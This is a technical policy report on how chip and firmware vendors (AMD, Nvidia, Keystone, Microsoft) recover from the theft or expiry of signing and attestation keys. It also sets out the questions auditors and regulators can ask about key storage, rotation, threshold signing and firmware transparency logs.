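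AMD's equivalent is the versioned chip endorsement key. The processor derives it from a secret in its fuses and the version numbers of its firmware, according to enclaive's *TCB Versioning*. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes how customers get a certificate for the key by sending AMD's server the chip's identifier and the version numbers. The server generates each certificate on request and doesn't store it. If no chip has that identifier, the server returns an error.

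This design would make it simple to certify existing devices again. If someone stole the intermediate key that signs these certificates, AMD could create another, certify it with the root, and issue new certificates the next time customers asked. AMD also lets customers download certificates for firmware it hasn't released yet, which helps operators prepare isolated machines for an update. Saved certificates, which are valid for seven years, would still carry the stolen key's signature, so operators would have to download new ones.

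AMD's design has three drawbacks in a theft:

- AMD can certify a chip's key without contacting the chip. On the EPYC 7003 processors, known as Milan, the version numbers allow more than 500 million combinations per chip, so AMD presumably calculates the keys from a stored copy of the chip's secret. A thief who copied that store would have the device keys of a whole product line.
- Every chip's certificate has the serial number zero. Revocation lists identify certificates by serial number, so AMD couldn't use one to revoke a single chip.
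- AMD binds the public half of each product's root key to every device, and its specification doesn't describe a way to change it. Replacing the root might therefore be much harder than replacing the intermediate key.

Keys that change with the firmware also depend on the secret seed they are derived from. The paper *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports extracting this seed from AMD's Milan processors with a software-only attack. Someone with the seed can calculate the key for any firmware version, including future ones, so updating the firmware wouldn't help.

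AMD offers cloud companies an alternative to the key derived from the chip's secret. According to the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, a customer's virtual machine can ask for a report signed with a loaded key, which the operator gets from AMD. After a theft, AMD could issue a different loaded key without anyone touching the processor.

### What Nvidia's chips are documented to support

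Nvidia's GPUs respond to attestation requests through SPDM, a standard from the industry body DMTF for checking a device's identity and firmware. SPDM lets a device hold up to eight certificate chains in numbered slots, with the manufacturer's normally in slot 0. Version 1.2 added commands to get a certificate signing request from a device and to load a new chain into a slot.

A device with a free slot can hold its old and new chains at the same time. Each verifier requests the chain whose root it trusts, so it matters much less whether the devices or the verifiers are ready first. Extra slots are optional, though, and a device may have only the manufacturer's. A new chain that certifies the same device key gives no protection if that key was stolen.

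Nvidia documents slots that customers can use on the ConnectX-8 network chip. Nvidia's *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes the endorsement keys in its GB200 switch units, and these keys might be more useful. Nvidia could encrypt a challenge that only one unit's security chip could decrypt, and use the reply to confirm that the attestation key was in the same chip. The chip's maker presumably sells similar chips to other companies, so Nvidia would still need a record of which ones it had installed. Nvidia doesn't describe a procedure for certifying these units again.

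There is less public evidence about the H100. A firmware update can change its attestation key, but not the device identity key in its fuses. Nvidia's public site for device certificates has root certificates, public keys and policies to download, but no procedure for certifying an existing GPU again.

Even if the H100 can't store a new device certificate, re-endorsement may still be possible, because the verifier could get the certificate from the driver or a server, as it already does for the model and provisioner certificates. Nvidia would have to change the verifier and would need a reliable factory list. A customer buying thousands of GPUs can ask Nvidia whether it has that list, where it keeps it, and whether it has ever tested re-endorsement.

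### Keystone's unshipped wallets

In October 2026 an intruder stole a key from Keystone, which makes small devices for storing cryptocurrency keys offline. Customers use the stolen key to check whether a device is genuine. According to Coinzeitung's *Daten-GAU bei Keystone*, the intruder got in through a flaw in a third-party monitoring tool on Keystone's website and also took customers' names and addresses.

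In the check that Keystone's *Web Authentication* describes, the company's website displays a code containing a random number, encrypted so that only a device with the right private key can read it. The device decrypts the number and shows eight digits, which the customer types into the website. Keystone said that a forger with the stolen key could build wallets that pass the check.

Keystone couldn't re-endorse its devices because the factory had written the stolen key into them, and nobody could erase or change it. The company therefore decided to destroy the 18,835 devices in its warehouse and stopped shipping until it could make new ones with a different key. Protos reported the same plan. This is the most expensive case from the fleet example, though for a much cheaper product. Keystone lost only its stock, because it didn't recall the devices it had already sold.

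Keystone discovered the intrusion on 20 October and used that date as the cut-off for devices already sold. According to *Kripto cüzdan üreticisi binlerce cihazı imha edecek*, customers who received a device before then could still rely on the check. Anyone who received one later should contact the company, even if the device passed.

The date of delivery works well for this purpose, because the customer usually knows it and a forger can't backdate it. But 20 October is a weak choice of cutoff, because Keystone only noticed the theft that day and the intruder may have had the key earlier. As the Adobe case showed, it is safer to choose a date well before the discovery. Unless Keystone had unpublished evidence of when the intrusion began, some of the wallets delivered in the weeks before 20 October deserved the same extra check.

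Other manufacturers have had similar problems with keys inside their products. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) acknowledged that an attacker who recovered the attestation key from one of the company's login devices could make a fraudulent device with a valid attestation.

### PKfail

Binarly, the company that analysed the MSI leak, announced in July 2024 that PC makers had shipped hundreds of products with a test key instead of their own platform key. It called the problem PKfail, after the platform key, which the PC's maker normally holds and which is at the top of the hierarchy that controls Secure Boot. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025), the platform key controls a set of key-exchange keys, which in turn control a list of certificates that the PC accepts at start-up and another list that it must reject.

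American Megatrends, which supplies firmware to many PC makers, had included the test key, labelled "DO NOT TRUST", in the code it gave them. The manufacturers were supposed to replace the key before selling their PCs, but about ten of them did not for some products. The private half of the key had leaked online. An attacker who had it and administrator access to an affected PC could add their own certificate to the accepted list and run malicious code before Windows started.

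The manufacturers had to issue firmware updates with new platform keys, and each owner had to install one. An attacker may already have added a certificate, and changing the platform key doesn't remove it, so the owner also has to restore the lists to a known state. The owner has to change the key first, because otherwise the attacker can use the old one to change the lists again.

A test key that nobody replaces is as dangerous as a stolen one. Whoever replaces the keys should therefore check which keys are in finished products, as well as the company's records of which keys it meant to install.

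### Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates

Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates began to expire in June 2026, though nobody had stolen the keys. Microsoft created replacements in 2023 and, according to Fedora Magazine's *What you need to know about the Microsoft Secure Boot certificate expiration* (2026), started signing other companies' start-up programs with the new key in October 2025 while still using the old one. The Fedora Linux project prepared a start-up program signed with more than one key so that both old and updated PCs would accept it.

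The change affected AI hardware because graphics cards carry their own firmware, called an option ROM, which the PC or server runs at start-up. With Secure Boot on, the machine checks this firmware's signature. Microsoft made many of these signatures with its 2011 key for outside companies, and the certificate for that key expired on 27 June 2026.

Beforehand, nobody seemed sure what would happen to the cards. ASUS's *Windows Secure Boot Certificate Expiration and Update Guidelines* warned that machines might block graphics firmware that had only a 2011 signature, at worst causing a black screen. An administrator wrote on a Microsoft forum that they were still waiting for an official answer from Nvidia about its GPUs, and another user replied in February that the old firmware would keep working.

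The other user was right. On 1 July, in a question session on a page that Heather_Poulsen had posted, a Microsoft engineer confirmed that the 2011 certificate would still validate firmware that was already signed, and that existing video cards would work without issues. Dell likewise told owners of its servers that installed systems would keep starting. The last of the 2011 certificates, which covers the Windows start-up program, expired on 19 October, and Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot* reported that PCs would keep starting normally.

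Machines without the new certificates can't receive updates to the early start-up process, including new entries for the list of software to reject. Some will never get the certificates. Kundu, in *Microsoft's Windows Secure Boot certificates just expired*, reports that Dell isn't updating devices whose support ended before 2026, and that HP PCs released in 2018 or earlier can't get the new firmware. Others get stuck because they need a new key-exchange key signed with the platform key. Microsoft can't sign it because the PC maker holds the platform key. ASUS's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and certificates updates* lists an error that appears when a PC can't find a new key-exchange key with this signature.

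The transition was mild only because the old keys were still secret. Expiry prevents Microsoft from making new signatures with them, but PCs still accept signatures from the old keys until someone removes or blocks the certificates. If a thief had the 2011 key for outside companies, those PCs would accept the thief's programs. Microsoft would have to block the old certificate, and every graphics card with only a 2011 signature would then fail the check, including Nvidia's, even though none of Nvidia's own keys had been stolen.

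Microsoft has made this less likely in future by replacing the old certificate with two, one for start-up programs and one for option ROMs. An operator whose servers need only graphics firmware can now accept the option ROM certificate without trusting other companies' start-up programs. The operator could prepare for theft of the 2011 key by listing the cards that have only a 2011 signature and asking their makers for updated firmware while the old certificate still works.

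## Storing and dividing vendor keys to limit the damage of a theft

The harm from a key theft depends heavily on decisions the vendor made years earlier. For example, MSI could not replace its leaked Boot Guard keys in machines it had already sold, and Keystone had the same problem with its wallets. Auditors, and regulators who plan to rely on a vendor's signatures, should ask about these decisions before a theft.

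An auditor should ask how the vendor stores each key. A vendor that says it keeps its keys in secure hardware may mean only its root key, and may store the factory keys that certify individual chips on ordinary servers.

### Where is the private key, and who can make it sign?

A vendor can keep a rarely used key offline. It signs with a device root key only when it adds or replaces an intermediate, so the machine that holds the key can stay switched off in a safe most of the time, where an intruder on the company's network can't reach it. The vendor needs a provisioner key to certify every chip the factory makes and a firmware key to sign every release, so the machines that hold those keys are usually connected to other systems.

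Signing keys on networked systems belong in hardware security modules (HSMs). If Nvidia had kept its two driver keys in HSMs, Lapsus$ could not have published them. But the group could still have requested signatures for as long as it had access, as the intruders at Adobe did. The auditor should ask who can submit a file for signing, whether a second person approves it, and who can edit the log of requests. If one staff account can both request signatures and edit the log, an intruder who controls it can hide the forgeries.

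The vendor will also have backups, because a company that loses its only copy of a firmware key can no longer update its chips. Each backup needs the same protection as the original, so the auditor should ask how many there are, where they are and who can restore them.

The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and software companies, already sets requirements for the certificates that operating systems accept from software publishers. Under its *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), publishers have had to keep their private keys in certified hardware since June 2023. When a certificate authority generates a root key, several people must take part and follow a written script. An auditor must watch the process or have a video recording of it, then report on whether the authority followed the script.

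These rules cover only publicly trusted code-signing certificates. Nvidia's keys for firmware, device identity and reference values appear to fall outside them because they belong to the company's own certificate system. A regulator who wants the same protection for those keys would have to require it separately.

### How old is the key, and what still accepts it?

Microsoft's loss of a signing key in 2023 shows why the auditor should ask about a key's age. In May and June of that year, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used the stolen key to forge login tokens, the signed statements that a mail server accepts as proof of who a user is. The group used these tokens to break into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber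 Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), from a US government inquiry, describes the group as affiliated with China.

Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, but Microsoft stopped replacing them after a major cloud outage linked to that process. It had no system to warn anyone that an old key was still active.

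The key should also have worked only for consumer mail. But Microsoft had begun publishing the public keys for its consumer and enterprise systems at one address, and had not adequately updated its developer software to tell them apart. Enterprise mail servers therefore checked that a token's signature was valid, but not that the right kind of key had made it. The Board concluded that the stolen key gave access to essentially any account on Microsoft's Exchange Online service. Retiring the key on time would have made it useless by 2023, and checking its type would have kept it from opening the State Department's mail.

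Microsoft never established how the group got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider while the company was creating the key. In September 2023 it publicly named a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails, as the most probable source. It later found no dump containing the key, but didn't correct its statement until March 2024. Microsoft acknowledged that its procedures had once allowed crash dumps to leave the secure signing environment. An auditor should ask whether a chip vendor's crash dumps and debugging files can leave its signing environment.

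Microsoft also kept its logs for too short a time. The Board heard that they typically went back only 30 days, so the intrusion may have started before 15 May, the date Microsoft had published. The CA/Browser Forum's rules require certificate authorities to keep their audit logs for at least two years, but even that wouldn't cover a key that stays in use for seven. A vendor should keep a key's signing log for as long as any checker accepts the key.

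A customer, the State Department, discovered the intrusion on 15 June when it noticed odd activity in a log that was then available only with a premium licence. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June. Two of the good practices that the Board found at cloud companies would help a company detect forgeries itself. One is to include private company data in each token, so that a thief who has only the key will leave it out. The other is to record every token when issuing it. For a chip vendor, the equivalent of the second practice would be to keep a complete list of its device certificates and signed firmware.

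According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), the company has since moved the keys for both consumer and enterprise tokens into hardware protection with automatic replacement. It also moved the service that signs consumer tokens into confidential virtual machines. Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new* reports that about 95% of the machines that sign enterprise tokens have also been moved into them. Confidential virtual machines rely on the processor maker's own attestation, so Microsoft's protection now depends partly on keys that other companies hold.

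For each of a chip vendor's keys, the auditor should ask when it was created, when it is due to be retired and how the last replacement went. It is a bad sign if staff are afraid to replace a key because the last attempt caused an outage. The auditor can also test each verifier by giving it a file with a valid signature from the wrong key. For example, a GPU's verifier should reject a GPU reference file that Nvidia has signed with its key for network cards.

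### How long can the key sign, and for which products?

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) cut the maximum lifetime of code-signing certificates from 39 months to 460 days, starting with those issued on 1 March 2026. The limit was still in the June 2026 version of the rules, and the Forum's *Posts by tag Code Signing* lists no later ballot on it up to September.

A shorter certificate lifetime helps only if the system that checks signatures enforces the expiry date. Windows did not enforce it for Nvidia's driver certificates, so the new limit would not have stopped the 2022 malware. Chips without a reliable clock cannot enforce an expiry date.

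The CA/Browser Forum's rules for timestamping suggest a better model for firmware. A timestamp certificate can be valid for up to 135 months, because people may need to check an old timestamp years later. But the authority can use the private key for only the first 15 months, and must normally remove it from its HSM within 18 months. A chip vendor could likewise sign firmware with a key for 15 months and then destroy the private key, while its chips continued to accept the firmware it had signed. A thief who broke in during month 20 could not steal that key, even though the chips never check a date.

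If each key needs its own place in a chip's fuses, replacing the key every 15 months would use up three places in under four years and 16 in 20 years. On a chip with a two-level check like Boot Guard's, an offline key can certify each new firmware key without using another fuse. The auditor should also ask for proof that the vendor destroyed every copy of the old key. The Forum's rules allow an authority to keep existing backups that contain a timestamping key after removing the key from its HSM.

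If a vendor signs the firmware of four chip generations with one key, its theft affects all four, whereas a separate key for each generation would confine the damage to one. Separating keys by purpose also helps, because a thief with one key for both firmware and reference values could forge a program and approve its hash. However, separate keys don't help much if they are all stored in one hardware security module (HSM) and the same staff accounts can use them. The auditor should ask for a list of which keys share equipment, accounts or administrators.

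### What Nvidia has published

Nvidia separates some of its keys well. It uses different roots for device identity and reference values, and an older menu on its certificate site (Nvidia, 2023) lists separate public keys for the software on its switches. The IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* shows that the signing certificate in the reference file for a ConnectX-7 network card comes from an intermediate specific to that product. A thief with that intermediate's key could not approve firmware for a GPU, as long as the GPU's verifier checks which product a certificate belongs to.

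The ConnectX-7 signing certificate is valid from January 2025 to the end of 2039, about 12 times the limit for code-signing certificates. A long lifetime is convenient for a product that customers may use for a decade, but Nvidia would have to rely on revocation to stop a thief from using a stolen key. The certificates for the H100's reference files appear to be much shorter-lived, since those in Intel's sample result expire in 2027.

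Nvidia's documents are less clear about where it keeps its keys. For its GB200 switch units, Nvidia says that a service called "ISS ORCA" stores and manages the root, and that a system called "ISS DLM" at its headquarters holds the product key. It doesn't explain either name or say whether the keys are offline or in HSMs.

Nvidia's certificate site also has a "Certificate Policies" section. Certificate issuers normally use these policies to describe how they protect and replace keys, so the auditor should read them first and then ask Nvidia about anything they leave out. The site covers device identity and reference values, so the auditor may need to ask about firmware keys separately. The auditor should also ask who responds to the site's problem-reporting form, and how quickly, because in Microsoft's case the first warning came from a customer.

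### How many people would an intruder have to control?

With multi-party signing, no single person or machine can produce a signature. In the simplest version, one HSM holds the whole key and signs only after, for example, two of three employees approve the request. This stops one dishonest employee, but an intruder who finds a flaw in the HSM could get the key.

A threshold signature removes that weak point by dividing the key into shares. Any two of three holders can sign together without revealing their shares, and the result passes the same check as an ordinary signature. Chips already in use will accept it because the public key has not changed. The holders should generate their shares together so that the whole key never exists in one place. A vendor can also divide an existing key, but this does not protect against copies made earlier.

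Suppose a signing key is split among three holders so that any two shares are enough to sign, and each holder independently has a 5% chance of losing their share to an intruder during the key's life. The probability that an intruder gets exactly two shares is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or about 0.71%, and the probability of getting all three is 0.05³, or about 0.01%. The chance that an intruder can sign is therefore about 0.7%, compared with 5% if a single holder kept the whole key.

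But the holders may not be independent. If all three run the same signing software, one flaw could expose them all. Suppose such a flaw accounts for 2 percentage points of each holder's 5% risk. The chance that the two-of-three rule fails then rises to about 2.3%, with nearly nine-tenths of that due to the shared software. Requiring all three holders to sign would reduce the chance only to 2.0%. Shared staff can be even worse. If one administrator can reset the accounts of two holders, an intruder needs only that administrator's account. If that account has a 5% chance of compromise, the vendor is no safer than with a single holder.

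Requiring more signatures also makes signing less reliable. The last column of this table assumes that each holder is unreachable 10% of the time.

| Rule | Intruder can sign, independent holders | Intruder can sign, shared software | Vendor can't sign when it needs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 0.01% | 2.0% | 27.1% |

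Requiring two of three holders to sign is better than relying on one holder in every column. But if the vendor suspects one of the three and suspends them, it needs both of the others, and its chance of being unable to sign rises from 2.8% to 19%. This would probably happen during an incident, when the vendor urgently needs to sign a fix. A fourth or fifth holder would lower that risk. If enough holders lose their shares permanently, the vendor loses the key, and chips without a spare key slot can never receive another update.

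The holders also need to check what they are signing. If all three approve whatever the build server sends them, an intruder who alters the code on that server will get three valid approvals. Each holder could instead build the firmware from its source code on a separate machine and sign only if the hashes match. This catches changes to the build server's output, but not malicious code already in the source.

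The CA/Browser Forum's rules have a heading for control by several people ("n out of m") but no requirement under it. A vendor that meets those rules may therefore still let one person authorise a signature, so the auditor should ask how many people must approve each one.

### Can anyone outside the vendor refuse?

A chip's permanent code can require firmware to be signed by both the vendor and the chip's owner. A thief who has only the vendor's key then can't run forged firmware on an honest owner's machines. Caliptra, an open design for a security processor, provides for an owner's signature. The second signature doesn't protect a cloud customer from a dishonest operator, because the operator holds the owner's key and can sign the forged firmware.

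Requiring a regulator's signature as well as the vendor's would deal with that case, and with chip owners who want to evade export rules. An owner who bought a stolen vendor key would still need the regulator's approval to load altered firmware. The regulator's key would be useless on its own, so this would add less risk than giving the regulator a key that could switch chips off.

However, the regulator could then block or delay security fixes. If a vendor finished a fix on Friday for a flaw that attackers were already using, and the regulator's office was closed until Monday, every affected chip would be exposed for an extra weekend. Foreign governments are also unlikely to accept a US regulator's veto over the firmware in their data centres. Signers from several countries might be more acceptable and would make it harder for one government to compel a signature, but they would also slow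 down fixes.

### Would anyone notice a forgery?

A vendor can also publish the hash of each firmware release in a log to which anyone can add entries but from which nobody can quietly remove them. The check would work as follows:

1. The vendor signs a release and submits its hash. The log returns a short proof that it has recorded the entry.
2. The customer's verifier accepts a GPU's measurement only if the vendor has signed the matching reference value and there is proof that the hash is in the log.
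3. The vendor regularly compares the log with its own list of releases.

Without a log of firmware hashes, a thief who holds both the firmware and reference-value keys would pass attestation. With the log, verifiers reject the forged hash unless the thief submits it, and then the vendor can find it. The proof that a hash is in the log is small because the log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole log. For a million entries, the proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

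The log doesn't stop a chip from running forged firmware, and it doesn't help customers whose verifiers never check it. It also fails if the thief can forge the earliest firmware and make the chip report the hash of a genuine release. A dishonest log operator could also show one version of the log to a victim and another to everyone else. To prevent this, several independent organisations can sign the log's latest hash, and verifiers can require signatures from most of them.

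In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from iPhones on servers with Apple's own chips, the phone sends a request only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Nvidia's service for reference values is less strict. According to the IETF's account, one public address lists the available files and another returns each file with its hash and the date of its last update. An auditor could save every file daily and look for unexpected changes. This would expose a false file that Nvidia's service gave to everyone, but not one that a thief sent to a single customer.

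### Does anything answer to a different root?

A second certificate from someone other than the vendor, as on Nvidia's ConnectX-8 network chip, lets a customer recognise a chip after someone steals the vendor's root key. A specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs, lets several organisations certify one device at the same time, each under its own root. The customer's verifier chooses which certificate to request. This arrangement doesn't protect against forged firmware that can use the chip's private keys.

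Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* states that the certificate chain for every identity key in a GB200 switch system ends at an Nvidia certificate authority, so an auditor should ask whether the next generation of GPUs will let customers install their own certificates.

Petrie and his co-authors proposed a separate guarantee processor to monitor an AI chip. It would do more to limit the damage of a theft if a different company made it and signed its firmware. A thief with the AI chip vendor's firmware key could then forge firmware for the AI chip, but that firmware could not make the guarantee processor sign a false report. However, the guarantee processor can report accurately only on what it can observe, such as the data entering and leaving the AI chip, and a thief with the guarantee processor's update key could still defeat it.

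The external security chip on some H100 boards resembles a guarantee processor because it is separate hardware from another manufacturer. However, a separate chip is not necessarily independent of Nvidia's root key, since a thief with that key could also forge the identities of the external security chips in Nvidia's switch units.

### Which protections can a vendor still add?

A regulator can ask for some of these measures now, but others have to be in the chip before it leaves the factory.

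| Measure | Can the vendor add it for chips already sold? | Public evidence of use with AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Offline root keys and HSMs | Yes, but this doesn't remove earlier copies of a key | Nvidia doesn't specify either for its GB200 switch units |
| Separate keys | Yes for reference values; for firmware, only if the chip can accept another key | Nvidia separates its identity and reference-value keys; its firmware keys are undocumented |
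| Destroying firmware keys after a short signing period | Only if the chip can accept a replacement | None known |
| Threshold signatures | Yes, because the public key stays the same | None known |
| Owner's or regulator's signature | No, unless the start-up code already checks for one | Part of the Caliptra design, which is newer than the H100 |
| Public log of firmware | Yes for verifiers; no for the chip's own start-up check | Apple's Private Cloud Compute |
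| Customer's own certificate chain | Only if the device has a free slot or the verifier can get the chain elsewhere | Nvidia's ConnectX-8, a network chip |
| Guarantee processor | No, for the sealed design that Petrie and colleagues propose | None; it is still a proposal |

"None known" is weak evidence that vendors don't use threshold signatures, because a vendor could adopt them without visibly changing its products. The auditor would have to ask, and should watch the key-share holders make a signature. For measures that have to be built into the chip, a large customer has the most influence before it orders the next generation, when it can refuse to buy unless the start-up code supports a second signature or a spare key.
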